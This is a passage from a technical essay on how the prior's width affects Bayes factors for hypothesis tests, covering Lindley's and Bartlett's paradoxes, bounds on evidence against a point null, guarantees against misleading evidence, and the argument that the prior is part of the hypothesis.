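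Jeffreys described this before Lindley did. Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through his papers from 1935 onwards and argue that he regarded it as a merit, since a thorough search that finds nothing should count for more than a brief one. The number of standard errors at which the evidence is neutral therefore rises with the sample size. For τ = 1, BF10 equals 1 at z = 2.0 with 50 measurements, at 2.9 with 5,000 and at 3.7 with a million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes this slow rise to a log n term and finds no deficiency in either the Bayesian or the frequentist framework.

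Cousins shows that the conflict also arises when the null is a small region around zero rather than an exact point, provided the region is much narrower than the measurement error and the error is much narrower than the prior.

The statistician Maurice Bartlett corrected Lindley in the same year. Lindley's prior under H1 was uniform over an interval, but his formula omitted the interval's length. With the length included, BF10 is inversely proportional to it, so doubling the interval halves the Bayes factor. If the interval covers the whole number line, BF10 is zero whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Wagenmakers and Ly point out that Jeffreys had reached the same conclusion in 1935.

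Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, distinguish Lindley's problem from Bartlett's and consider only Bartlett's serious in practice. Lindley's requires z to stay the same as n grows, which rarely happens with real data. If the null is true, z is seldom more than 2 from zero. A true effect makes z grow with √n, so a z just past the threshold becomes less and less likely to occur alongside one. Bartlett's problem arises with data already collected, whenever an analyst picks a wide prior to seem neutral.

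A psychokinesis experiment reanalysed by Ormerod and colleagues shows how much the width can matter. A subject tried to influence an electronic random event generator and scored 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%, with a p-value of about 0.0003. With a common default prior that gives extra weight to success rates near 0 and 1, BF10 is 0.053, clear evidence against any psychic influence. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives 0.084. But both priors allow for success rates such as 20% or 90%, which hardly anyone who believes in psychokinesis expects. A uniform prior from 0.49 to 0.51 gives a BF10 of 4.2 in favour of an influence, and one from 0.499 to 0.501 gives 42.

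To avoid this problem, Bartlett suggested shrinking the prior scale in proportion to 1/√n, since researchers who plan a large study presumably expect a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly object that people collect large samples for other reasons, such as generous funding or a cheap online survey. They also object that under this rule the data could never strongly support the null. If τ = 1/√n, for example, nτ² is always 1 and BF10 can't fall below 0.71.

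### When the verdict reverses

In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, Robert (2015) complained that Jeffreys's choice of scale for his own default prior "involves arbitrariness to a rather high degree" and asked for a study of how the scale affects the result. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, answers with a theorem about the normal-mean formula. For |z| above 1, BF10 climbs from 1 to its peak and then sinks towards zero, so it must pass through 1 exactly once on the way down. Lovric calls this the flip point. Writing k for nτ², setting BF10 to 1 and taking logarithms gives:

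(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z² k

The data favour H1 at any prior scale below the flip point and H0 at any scale above it. Every result that is significant at the 5% level has a flip point, because its |z| is above 1.96.

Lovric's main example has z = 2 and n = 50, as in the table above. The solution is k = 49.44, which puts the flip point at τ = 0.99. An analyst with τ = 0.8 gets a BF10 of 1.21 and favours an effect. A colleague with τ = 1.5 gets 0.68 and favours no effect. Kass and Raftery call Bayes factors in this range hardly worth mentioning, so only a faint preference reverses, and two careful analysts would both call the data inconclusive.

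The flip point moves out quickly as z grows and moves in as the sample grows:

| z | p-value | Flip point, n = 50 | Flip point, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.134 | τ = 0.34 | τ = 0.034 |
| 1.96 | 0.050 | τ = 0.91 | τ = 0.091 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | τ = 3.20 | τ = 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.003 | τ = 12.7 | τ = 1.27 |

With 50 measurements and z = 3, only someone who expected effects of a dozen standard deviations would favour the null, and hardly anyone does. With 5,000 measurements and the same z, the Bayes factor starts to favour the null at τ = 1.27, which is much closer to the priors researchers use.

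Lovric's most extreme case is a trial with n = 5,000 and z = 1.96, where the observed mean is 0.028. BF10 is 1.61 with a prior scale of τ = 0.05 and 0.048 with τ = 2, a 33-fold difference. Lovric describes these choices as scientifically defensible, which is doubtful for the wider one. It gives a 62% probability to effects larger than one standard deviation, and few people would recruit 5,000 patients to look for an effect they could detect with 50. But even with τ = 0.707, BF10 is 0.14, about a twelfth of its value at τ = 0.05.

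The reversal also occurs with Cauchy priors, which have heavier tails than normal priors. Lovric repeated the z = 2 calculation with them and found a BF10 of about 1.1 at a scale of 0.6 and about 0.77 at a scale of 1. At a scale of 0.707, the default that Tendeiro et al. used for their depression example, the BF10 is almost exactly 1.

Much of this was known. The formula is standard, and Jeffreys and Bartlett had shown what happens when the prior becomes very wide. Since the Bayes factor is above 1 for some narrower priors, it has to cross 1 somewhere. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) had already solved the same equation for any chosen value of the Bayes factor, though it uses the smaller of the two solutions, to find how narrow a prior centred on zero must be before an original finding stops being convincing. Lovric adds the explicit equation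 for the crossing at 1, a proof that there is only one, and the observation that every significant result has such a crossing. Lovric also shifts the emphasis from Lindley's conflict between a Bayesian and a user of p-values to a conflict between two Bayesians who agree on everything but τ.

### What more data do

In estimation, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, and Cousins remarks that people used to this are surprised to find that the Bayes factor behaves differently. Suppose the observed mean is 0.2 at each of three sample sizes, and two analysts use τ = 1 and τ = 2:

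| n | BF10, τ = 1 | BF10, τ = 2 | Estimate of μ, τ = 1 | Estimate of μ, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.196 ± 0.140 | 0.199 ± 0.141 |
| 500 | 965 | 490 | 0.200 ± 0.045 | 0.200 ± 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 3.7 × 10^41 | 1.9 × 10^41 | 0.200 ± 0.014 | 0.200 ± 0.014 |

The estimates are the mean and standard deviation of the posterior distribution of μ under H1. The two analysts' estimates are close at n = 50 and indistinguishable at n = 500, yet the second analyst's Bayes factor stays at about half the first's.

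The posterior is the likelihood multiplied by the prior, then rescaled so that its total is 1. A wide prior is almost flat over the narrow range of μ where the likelihood is not negligible, so doubling τ roughly halves the product there. Rescaling cancels this change in the posterior, but the marginal likelihood is the total before rescaling, so this change remains in the Bayes factor.

The Savage–Dickey ratio expresses the same dependence on the prior's width. When the point null is μ = 0, BF10 is the height of the prior at zero divided by the height of the posterior at zero, both under H1. Doubling the prior's width τ halves the prior height and, with plenty of data, hardly changes the posterior height, so BF10 roughly halves.

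The halving is exact only in the limit where the effect is small compared with τ. In general, with many measurements, changing the prior multiplies BF10 by the ratio of the new prior's height to the old one's at the estimate of μ. If the old prior was so narrow that the estimate lay in its tail, widening it raises BF10. The ratio depends on the estimate and not on n, so collecting more data does not bring it to 1.

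Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, give a starker example. They compare two logistic regressions, which are models for yes-or-no outcomes. One has only an intercept, and the other also has a slope, on a scale where they expect the slope to be of order 1. Changing the prior standard deviation of the slope from 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 100 but hardly changes the estimates of the intercept and slope. They concede that someone who understands the units of a physics problem should be able to set the prior to within an order of magnitude. But small factors multiply in models with many parameters, so doubling the prior scale for each of ten parameters, for instance, can change the Bayes factor a thousandfold.

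*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, shows the effect in ordinary research. The researchers compared several versions of the dialogue with a baseline and recomputed each Bayes factor with prior standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. For one version, BF10 was 0.22, 0.11 and 0.056, roughly halving each time the width doubled. For another, it was 0.47, 0.23 and 0.12, which on Kass and Raftery's scale moves from hardly worth mentioning to "positive" evidence of no difference. No comparison changed direction, and the paper concludes that the pattern does not depend on the prior's width. That is true of the direction of the evidence, but the strength of the evidence for no difference depends heavily on the width.

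But the two analysts in the table eventually agree about which hypothesis is right. If the observed mean stays at 0.2, BF10 passes 1 after about 120 measurements for the analyst with τ = 1 and after about 160 for the one with τ = 2. By 500 measurements, both have overwhelming evidence of an effect. The logarithm of BF10 grows in proportion to n when H1 is true, while doubling τ only subtracts a roughly constant 0.7 from it. If the observed mean is 0.02, BF10 passes 1 after about 25,000 and 29,000 measurements, respectively.

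When the null is true, z stays small and BF10 shrinks roughly as 1/(τ√n). It goes to zero slowly for both analysts, and the one with τ = 1 needs four times as many measurements as the one with τ = 2 to reach the same support for the null. O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, gives the general result for nested models, in which one hypothesis is a special case of the other. The prior's contribution to the log Bayes factor stays bounded while the rest grows without limit, so the Bayes factor eventually favours the true model. The prior scale therefore matters most for small effects and moderate samples, where BF10 is not yet far from 1.

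### Priors of infinite width

A researcher who wants to avoid choosing τ might give every value of μ the same weight c. This prior is improper, because its total weight is infinite for any positive c. It still usually works in estimation, since c cancels from the numerator and denominator of the posterior.

In the Bayes factor, c appears only in the marginal likelihood of H1, since the point null has no parameter to put a prior on. For the normal mean, averaging the likelihood with weight c gives:

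BF10 = c × √(2π/n) × exp(z²/2)

With z = 2 and n = 50, BF10 is 2.62c. If c = 1 the data favour an effect, and if c = 0.1 they favour the null by almost 4 to 1. Flatness doesn't determine c, because the prior is flat for either value. Setting c to 1 by convention doesn't help, because the prior then has a weight of 1 per unit of μ. A researcher who switches from metres to centimetres would multiply BF10 by 100 without changing the data or the hypotheses. O'Hagan notes that when both hypotheses have improper priors, the Bayes factor depends on the ratio of two such unspecified constants.

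An improper prior used directly gives a Bayes factor that the analyst can make as large or small as they like. This problem differs from Bartlett's "silly answer", in which ever wider proper priors each give a definite Bayes factor, and these factors approach zero.

Some analysts allow one exception, when both hypotheses contain the same unknown quantity, such as the standard deviation of the measurements. They put the same improper prior on it in each and let the constants cancel. Robert (2015) disputes this too, arguing that a parameter with the same symbol in two models need not be the same quantity. Adding a second explanatory variable to a regression, for example, changes what the first coefficient and the remaining scatter mean.

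Statisticians have devised ways to fix the constant, such as using part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one, but Robert's 2013 paper argues that the failure makes sense. Someone who is completely undecided about μ under H1 has no definite alternative to the special value zero and so no basis for choosing H1. Jeffreys, considering the same difficulty, wrote that if somebody has seriously suggested that a parameter is zero, that is already some reason to presume that it is fairly small, and the prior under H1 should reflect this.

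## What holds whichever prior is used

Widening the prior can push BF10 for a point null arbitrarily close to zero, but no prior can raise it without limit. For 50 measurements with z = 2, BF10 cannot exceed 2.24 under any normal prior centred on zero, however wide. Statisticians have found similar upper limits for wider classes of priors, and a guarantee about misleading evidence that holds for every proper prior. Some comparisons hardly change with the prior.

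### The most evidence a result can give against a point null

Whatever the prior, a Bayes factor against a simple null cannot exceed the largest likelihood ratio, which for a normal mean is exp(z²/2), or about 7.4 when z = 2. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, credit this result to Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963). Only a prior that puts all its weight on the observed mean reaches the bound, and only someone who had already seen the data could choose that prior. The psychologist Alexander Etz, in *Understanding Bayes*, calls it the "oracle prior".

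Berger and Sellke therefore looked for the ceiling under more reasonable priors. If the prior must be symmetric about zero, the one that reaches the ceiling puts half its weight on the observed mean and half on its mirror image. The data are very improbable under the mirror image, so the ceiling is about half of exp(z²/2). If the prior must also have a single peak at zero, so that it doesn't single out any particular effect size, the ceiling is reached by a uniform distribution around zero. For z = 1.96, this distribution extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction. If the prior must be normal and centred on zero, the ceiling is the peak of the curve in the previous section, exp[(z² − 1)/2]/z, which Edwards, Lindman and Savage had also found. The last two ceilings are 1 when |z| is 1 or less.

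The table converts these results to the largest possible BF10. Its last column is for a formula that uses only the p-value.

| p-value | z | Any prior | Symmetric | Symmetric, one peak | Normal | −1/(e p ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.645 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.960 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.046 | 2.000 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.576 | 28 | 14 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
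| 0.001 | 3.291 | 225 | 112 | 55 | 41 | 53 |

A reader who starts with even odds and sees a p-value of 5% should still give the null a probability of at least 13%, whatever their prior on the parameter. If that prior is symmetric with one peak, the minimum is 29%. To get the null down to 5% with a symmetric prior, a reader would have to start with the null at only 15% and use the symmetric prior that most favours the alternative.

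Berger and Sellke also express this as a frequency. If an astronomer looks back over many tests in which half of the nulls were true, and picks out those with results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from zero, at least 22% of the nulls in that group will have been true, however large the real effects were in the tests where the null was false. The familiar 5% is instead how often a true null gives a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

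*Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) derives similar ceilings for binomial data as well as normal data. For the coin that lands HHHHHT, the ceiling on the Bayes factor for bias drops from 4.29 to 2.1 if the prior must be symmetric about 1/2, and to 1.6 if it must also have a single peak.

A researcher who predicted the direction of an effect can use a half-normal prior, which covers only positive values. Etz shows that this nearly doubles the maximum Bayes factor for normal priors, to 4.1 at a p-value of 5% and 13 at 1%. The maximum across all priors doesn't change, because the single alternative that gives it was already on the predicted side.

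### A ceiling from the p-value alone

The formula in the table's last column treats the p-value itself as the data. If the null is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The formula assumes that under the alternative small p-values are more common, with density ξp^(ξ−1) for some ξ between 0 and 1. The Bayes factor is then just this density at the observed p. It is largest when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives:

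BF10 ≤ −1/(e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e, or about 0.37

For larger p-values the ceiling is 1. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) attributes the formula to Vovk (1993) and to Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001). The formula gives a ceiling of 2.46 at p = 0.05 and, as *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) notes, 13.89 at p = 0.005.

The ceiling depends on the assumed family of densities. If the density under the alternative has the form β(1 − p)^(β−1) with β above 1, which also makes small p-values more common, the ceiling at p = 0.05 is 7.55. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) credits this result to Held and Ott. For a normal mean, 7.55 is higher than any prior can reach. The formula's ceiling of 2.46 can be too low, since the best symmetric prior reaches 3.4 at the same p-value. The formula is a good guide for priors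 that peak at zero and fall away on both sides, as the table shows, but it isn't a limit on every prior.

The ceiling on the Bayes factor also depends on how many parameters are tested. *Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (2013) extends the ceiling for normal priors to several parameters. For two parameters, it equals −1/(e p ln p) exactly. At p = 0.05 it is 2.1 for one parameter and 2.5 for two, and it approaches 3.9 as the number grows. The ceiling over all priors soon becomes too high to be useful. With five parameters and p = 0.05, it is about 250, because the best-fitting alternative can fit a lot of noise.

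### What a ceiling can and can't show

Steven Goodman, who argued for Bayes factors to doctors in 1999, popularised the name "minimum Bayes factor" for exp(−z²/2). This is the smallest possible BF01, and so the reciprocal of the largest possible BF10. At p = 0.05 it is 0.15, or 1/6.8.

If no prior in a reasonable class gives a BF10 above 2.5, the data aren't strong evidence against the null for anyone whose prior is in that class, and nobody has to choose a single prior to reach that conclusion. This is the best use of these upper bounds, and it undermines the habit of treating p = 0.05 as strong evidence. But a high upper bound doesn't show that the evidence is strong. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes this point about the p-value formula, and Berger and Sellke make it about their own bounds.

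The ceilings depend only on z or p, as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out, whereas an actual Bayes factor also depends on the sample size n. At p = 0.05 the ceiling for normal priors is 2.1 for any n, but in Robert's example of Lindley's paradox BF10 was 0.053. Reading the 2.1 as the Bayes factor there would mistake evidence for the null for evidence against it.

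Berger and Sellke give an even stranger example, in which someone takes only two measurements and doesn't know their standard deviation. The likelihood function for the mean then has the shape of a Cauchy distribution, with very heavy tails. For a single Cauchy observation with a p-value of 5%, the ceiling on BF10 for symmetric one-peaked priors is 14.5, compared with 2.4 for a normal mean. As the observation moves further from zero, this ceiling rises, but BF10 for any fixed prior approaches 1, because every plausible centre then predicts the observation about equally well.

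Across all normal priors, the Bayes factor against a point null has an upper bound but, as Kass and Raftery note, no lower bound above zero. Bounds over these priors can therefore limit the evidence against the null but not the evidence for it.

Berger and Sellke prove that the ceiling for symmetric priors stays the same when the null covers a small interval around zero instead of only zero, provided the observed mean is at least one standard error outside the interval. For Bayes factors in general, Etz's *Sunday Bayes* quotes Berger and Delampady's advice that a point null is a reasonable approximation to an interval no wider than half a standard error.

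### How often the data can mislead

Another result needs no restriction on the shape of the prior. If H0 is simple and the parameter prior under H1 is proper and fixed before the data, the average BF10 over the data that H0 would produce is exactly 1:

E[BF10 | H0] = ∫ [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] × P(D | H0) dD = ∫ P(D | H1) dD = 1

k × P(BF10 ≥ k | H0) ≤ E[BF10 | H0] = 1

When the null is true, the average of BF10 over all possible data is 1, whichever prior is used under H1. Averaging multiplies each BF10 by P(D | H0), which cancels its denominator and leaves P(D | H1), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible data. The chance of a BF10 of k or more is then at most 1/k, because such results contribute at least k times their probability to the average. (If H1 allows data that H0 rules out, the average is below 1 and the limit still holds.) The statistician I. J. Good credited the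 result about the average to Alan Turing.

Six flips of a fair coin show how this works. With a uniform prior under "biased", BF10 depends only on the number of heads:

| Heads in six flips | BF10 for "biased" | Probability if the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 9.14 | 3.1% |
| 1 or 5 | 1.52 | 18.8% |
| 2 or 4 | 0.61 | 46.9% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 31.3% |

The average, weighted by the last column, is 1. Most results favour the fair coin, and a few rare ones favour bias strongly enough to balance them. A BF10 of 9.14 comes up in 3.1% of experiments with a fair coin, well below the limit of 1/9.14, or 10.9%. *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025) discusses a test of Bayes factor software that simulates data under one hypothesis and checks whether the average is 1. The average can take a long time to settle because it depends heavily on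 rare results.

The limit of 1/k applies to both the narrow and the wide priors in the previous section. It holds even if someone recomputes the Bayes factor after every measurement and stops as soon as it reaches k, as long as the prior stays the same. This follows from a stronger inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

The guarantee requires the prior to be fixed in advance. If an analyst tests five parameters with normal data and, after seeing the data, takes the best-fitting values as the alternative, the ratio will reach 20 in 31% of experiments where the null is true, compared with at most 5% for a fixed prior. The guarantee also doesn't cover improper priors, because their total weight isn't 1, so the last step of the first line fails.

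The guarantee applies only when the null is true. It doesn't give the probability that the null is true, which still depends on the prior odds, and it doesn't limit misleading support for the null when there is a real effect. With τ = 100, the 1/k bound still holds, but 50 measurements with a mean of half a standard deviation (z = 3.5) give a BF10 of 0.73, which slightly favours no effect.

### When the null is composite

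If H0 covers several parameter values, the same proof bounds only the chance of a misleading result averaged over H0's parameter prior, and the chance can exceed 1/k for some values. *E-values* (2019) requires an e-value to average at most 1 under every parameter value in the null, and notes that a Bayes factor against a composite null need not meet this condition. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) describes the resulting error rates as expected rates, in which the prior determines which null values matter most.

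The coin that may be two-headed, fair or two-tailed shows how large the gap can be. After four heads, the person who had given the fair coin a prior probability of only 2% got a Bayes factor of 408 for "two-headed". If the guarantee held for each coin separately, a fair coin would produce such a result at most once in 408 tries, but it does so once in 16. The guarantee holds on average because this person thinks that a coin that isn't two-headed is fair only 2 times in 51, and 2/51 × 1/16 = 1/408.

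If a simple null is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of k or more against it is at most 1/k, even if the prior on the alternative is poorly chosen. If the null is composite, this limit is only as reliable as the prior on the null's parameters.

### Positive against negative

Many questions are about the direction of an effect, such as whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure on average, and not whether the effect is exactly zero. Suppose the average effect μ has a normal prior centred on zero. The right half of that prior is the parameter prior for the hypothesis that μ is positive, and the left half is the parameter prior for the hypothesis that μ is negative. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%, so the Bayes factor for positive over negative is the posterior probability that μ is positive divided by the posterior probability that it is negative.

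Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the posterior for this model. It is a normal distribution with mean nx̄/(n + 1/τ²) and variance 1/(n + 1/τ²). The posterior mean is therefore z × √[nτ²/(1 + nτ²)] posterior standard deviations from zero. With z = 2 and n = 50, as before:

| Prior scale (τ) | BF10 against μ = 0 | "Positive" against "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 7.1 |
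| 0.245 | 2.24 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 42 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 43 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 43 |

An analyst who uses τ = 0.8 and one who uses τ = 1.5 disagree about whether the data favour an effect, but they agree that the data favour a positive effect over a negative one by about 40 to 1. Widening the prior lowers the probability of the data under both "positive" and "negative" by almost the same factor, so their ratio barely changes. The ratio changes substantially only when the prior is about as narrow as the standard error of 0.14, or narrower. Using such a prior means assuming that the effect is tiny, which makes its sign hard to determine.

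As τ grows, the ratio approaches (1 − p/2)/(p/2), where p is the two-sided p-value, so here a Bayesian and a user of p-values largely agree. George Casella and Roger Berger (1987) objected that the conflict James Berger and Thomas Sellke reported between p-values and Bayesian evidence had been shown only for point nulls, and they warned against dismissing p-values on that basis.

Predicting a direction doesn't by itself make the Bayes factor insensitive to the prior. If "positive" is compared with exactly zero, the Bayes factor for z = 2 is 2.4 at τ = 0.8 and 1.3 at τ = 1.5, and it falls below 1 at about τ = 2. The ratio of "positive" to "negative" also changes if the priors on the two sides have different widths. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.8 on the positive side and 8 on the negative side, it rises from 40 to about 400, because most of the negative effects that the wider prior allows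 are far too large to fit the data.

Comparisons of order work the same way. The means of three groups can come in six orders, and if the prior treats the groups alike, each order has a prior probability of 1/6. The Bayes factor between two orders is the ratio of their posterior probabilities, and it levels off as the prior widens. The Bayes factor for one order against the unrestricted hypothesis, which allows all six, is that order's posterior probability divided by 1/6. It also levels off, but it can't exceed 6, however much data there are. Likewise, the Bayes factor for "positive" against "positive or negative" can't exceed 2.

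### Parameters that both hypotheses share

Most real hypotheses contain quantities that nobody is testing, such as the average blood pressure of untreated patients. These need priors too, but the choice often matters little if both hypotheses give such a quantity the same prior. With plenty of data, the marginal likelihood of a hypothesis is roughly the product of the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, the height of the prior there, and the size of the region of values that fit almost as well. Only the height depends on the prior. For a parameter that both hypotheses share, the height appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Bayes factor, and it nearly cancels if the best-fitting value is nearly the same under both.

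Suppose a treated group and a control group of 100 people each have means of 1.28 and 1.00 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, which gives z = 2 again. Under H0 the treatment has no effect, and under H1 the effect has a normal prior with τ = 0.8. Both hypotheses also need a baseline, which the analyst defines as the mean for untreated people. If the baseline has a normal prior centred on zero, BF10 is 1.40 when the scale of that prior is 1 and 1.21 when it is 10. With the baseline scale kept at 10, widening the prior on the effect tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, reduces BF10 from 1.21 to 0.13.

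BF10 changes slightly, from 1.40 to 1.21, because the best-fitting baseline differs between the hypotheses. Under H1 it is 1.00, the mean of the control group. Under H0 the treatment does nothing, so it is 1.14, the mean of both groups combined. The narrower prior is about 16% higher at 1.00 than at 1.14, which slightly favors H1. If the analyst defines the baseline as the average of the two groups' means, its best-fitting value is 1.14 under both hypotheses. The prior on the baseline then cancels exactly, and BF10 is 1.21 whatever the prior's width.

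Kass and Raftery state the general conditions, drawing on Jeffreys and on later work by Kass and Vaidyanathan. The shared parameter must have the same prior under both hypotheses, and under H1 that prior must be independent of the prior on the tested parameter. The data's information about the two parameters must also be separate close to the null, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the other. This is called null orthogonality, and the average of the two groups' means satisfies it. The true effect must also be zero or within a few standard errors of it. If the effect is much larger, the Bayes factor will soon be decisive anyway. Under these conditions, changing the prior on the shared parameter changes the Bayes factor by a proportion that shrinks like 1/n, or like 1/√n without orthogonality.

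This is also why Kass and Raftery see little problem with using the same improper prior on a shared parameter. Robert's objection concerns cases where orthogonality fails. In the regression example, the best-fitting value of the first coefficient changes when the added variable is correlated with the first variable.

### Recognising a sensitive comparison

A Bayes factor is sensitive to the width of a prior when widening it lowers the marginal likelihood of one hypothesis but not the other. One warning sign is a comparison between a sharp hypothesis and a diffuse one, such as "exactly zero" and "some effect". A small interval around zero also counts as sharp, although it has a free parameter like its rival, because widening the prior on large effects doesn't lower its marginal likelihood.

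The other warning sign is a difference in the number of free parameters. Each parameter that only one hypothesis has adds a prior density that nothing cancels. If one regression includes three predictors that the other lacks, doubling the prior scale of all three coefficients makes the larger model's marginal likelihood about eight times smaller, provided the priors are already wide compared with the estimates. If two regressions have three different predictors each, doubling all six scales lowers both marginal likelihoods about eightfold, and the Bayes factor hardly changes. The scales also have to be comparable, because doubling them for only one of the two regressions would change the Bayes factor about eightfold.

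## The reply that the parameter prior is part of the hypothesis

Many Bayesians accept that the result of testing a point null depends on the width of the prior, but they deny that this is a defect. In their view, a hypothesis consists of a formula for the data together with a prior on the formula's parameters. Two analysts who use different priors are therefore testing different hypotheses, and there is no reason to expect them to get the same answer.

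Vanpaemel (2010), in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing*, makes this case for psychology. The parameters of a psychological model usually stand for something, such as how fast people forget, and theories often include claims about it. The prior specifies which values are likely, unlikely or impossible under the theory. Suppose a theory of memory holds that after t days people retain a share e^(−bt) of what they learned, and that b is below 0.1 for well-rehearsed material. A prior that spreads b evenly from 0 to 5 allows people to forget 99% in a day. That prior belongs to a different theory, even though the formula is the same. Vanpaemel concludes that the prior is as much a part of the model as the equation, so a measure of evidence should depend on both.

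The coin from earlier sections fits this account well. HHHHHT gave a Bayes factor of 0.19 to someone who thought any bias must be towards tails, and 2.86 to someone who thought it must be towards heads. One hypothesis seems to have two Bayes factors if both people say "the coin is biased". But if they say "the coin leans to tails" and "the coin leans to heads", they are making different claims, and the flips count against the first and support the second.

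### What a specific prediction earns

Defenders of the reply also give a reason for the penalty on wide priors. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, connect it to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory earns credit by surviving tests it could easily have failed. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to pick three days out of thirty, so a success for the second theory is far more impressive.

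Their main example is an invented trial in which patients with post-traumatic stress disorder get psychotherapy either alone or with the drug MDMA. A baseline model gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 100% for each treatment. Under a vague hypothesis, psychotherapy alone helps fewer than half of patients and the combination helps more than half. Under a specific hypothesis, psychotherapy alone helps between 20% and 30% of patients and the combination helps between 70% and 80%. The vague hypothesis covers 25% of the possible pairs of rates and the specific one covers 1%.

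Each hypothesis's Bayes factor against the baseline is its posterior probability under the baseline model divided by its prior probability, as with the orders of three group means. The last row of the table shows the result for a trial in which the treatments do equally well.

| Successes (therapy alone, with MDMA) | Specific against baseline | Vague against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4, 3 of 4 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
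| 5 of 20, 15 of 20 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 of 20, 10 of 20 | 0.065 | 1 |

Data from eight patients support the specific hypothesis more strongly than data from forty support the vague one. The vague hypothesis can never get a Bayes factor above 4. The specific one can reach 100, but it also loses more support when it is wrong. Equal success rates count 15 to 1 against the specific hypothesis and neither for nor against the vague one.

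Vanpaemel wrote in 2020 that a severe test requires a hypothesis to rule out plausible outcomes. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that he doesn't specify how many, and that a hypothesis can only be tested against a rival. Though they disagree about these details, both treat the prior as the part of a theory that makes its predictions risky.

This is a good defence of averaging, since a theory that would have fit almost any result deserves less credit for the one that occurred. But it assumes that the ranges come from the theory. In the invented trial they didn't, because van Dongen and colleagues chose the positions of the ranges for symmetry. That is harmless in an illustration, but with a real treatment the ceiling of 100 would be useful only if something about the treatment gave reason to expect those particular rates.

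### Scoring one prior against another

If the prior is part of the hypothesis, data should be able to count against it. Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig argued in 2017 that data cannot falsify subjective priors, because an analyst must fix them before seeing the data and can't coherently adjust them afterwards. Quentin Gronau and Wagenmakers answer in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, on Bayesian Spectacles, that a Bayes factor can compare two priors just as it compares a prior with a point null.

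Their example is an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. Practitioners of Therapeutic Touch claim to feel a "human energy field" above a patient's skin. Fifteen of them put their hands through a screen and guessed which one Emily was holding her own hand over. They were right in 70 of 150 trials, slightly below chance. Gronau and Wagenmakers imagine three people who believe in the ability but have different priors on the rate of correct guesses.

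| Believer's prior on the rate of correct guesses | BF10 against guessing |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.14 |
| Above 1/2, mostly close to 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Above 1/2, mostly around 3/4 | 0.038 |

All three Bayes factors have the same denominator, the probability of the guesses under pure chance, so dividing one by another cancels it and leaves a Bayes factor between two priors. The cautious believer predicted the data 5.3 times as well as the optimistic one and 1.4 times as well as the one who gave every rate equal weight.

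Scores like these are limited because, as data about a single parameter accumulate, the Bayes factor between two smooth priors settles at the ratio of their heights at the true value. Robert pointed this out, and Gronau and Wagenmakers accept it. Robert also objected that choosing the best prior this way and then using it on the same data would count the data twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree and say that they only want to grade the priors, not pick one for a further analysis.

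A more serious problem for the reply is that it depends on someone knowing which prior expresses the theory of Therapeutic Touch, and the scores only show which prior best predicted the guesses. The cautious prior scored best because it was almost the same as the sceptic's hypothesis, and a prior concentrated even closer to 1/2 would have scored better still. But people who claim to treat illness by redirecting energy streams presumably expect to guess right more than 51% of the time.

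### Priors that no theory implies

Vanpaemel's argument is about models whose parameters are often described by theory. But in much hypothesis testing in psychology, the hypothesis is that one group will differ from another, and the analyst takes a prior from the software.

Robert raises this point against default Cauchy priors. Jeffreys's argument for a Cauchy distribution requires heavy tails but doesn't fix the scale, so Robert calls the choice arbitrary. He also quotes Ly, Verhagen and Wagenmakers, who wrote that Jeffreys's priors "do not represent substantive knowledge of the parameters". If that is right, one can't defend a default prior as a statement of what a theory predicts.

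Another of Robert's objections is harder to answer. The Cauchy prior is meant for the test, and if the test favours H1, the analyst is supposed to estimate the effect with a different prior. But if the prior is part of the hypothesis, changing it after the test means estimating the effect under a hypothesis that nobody tested. A defender can coherently use the same prior for testing and estimation, but then the default prior has to be suitable for both.

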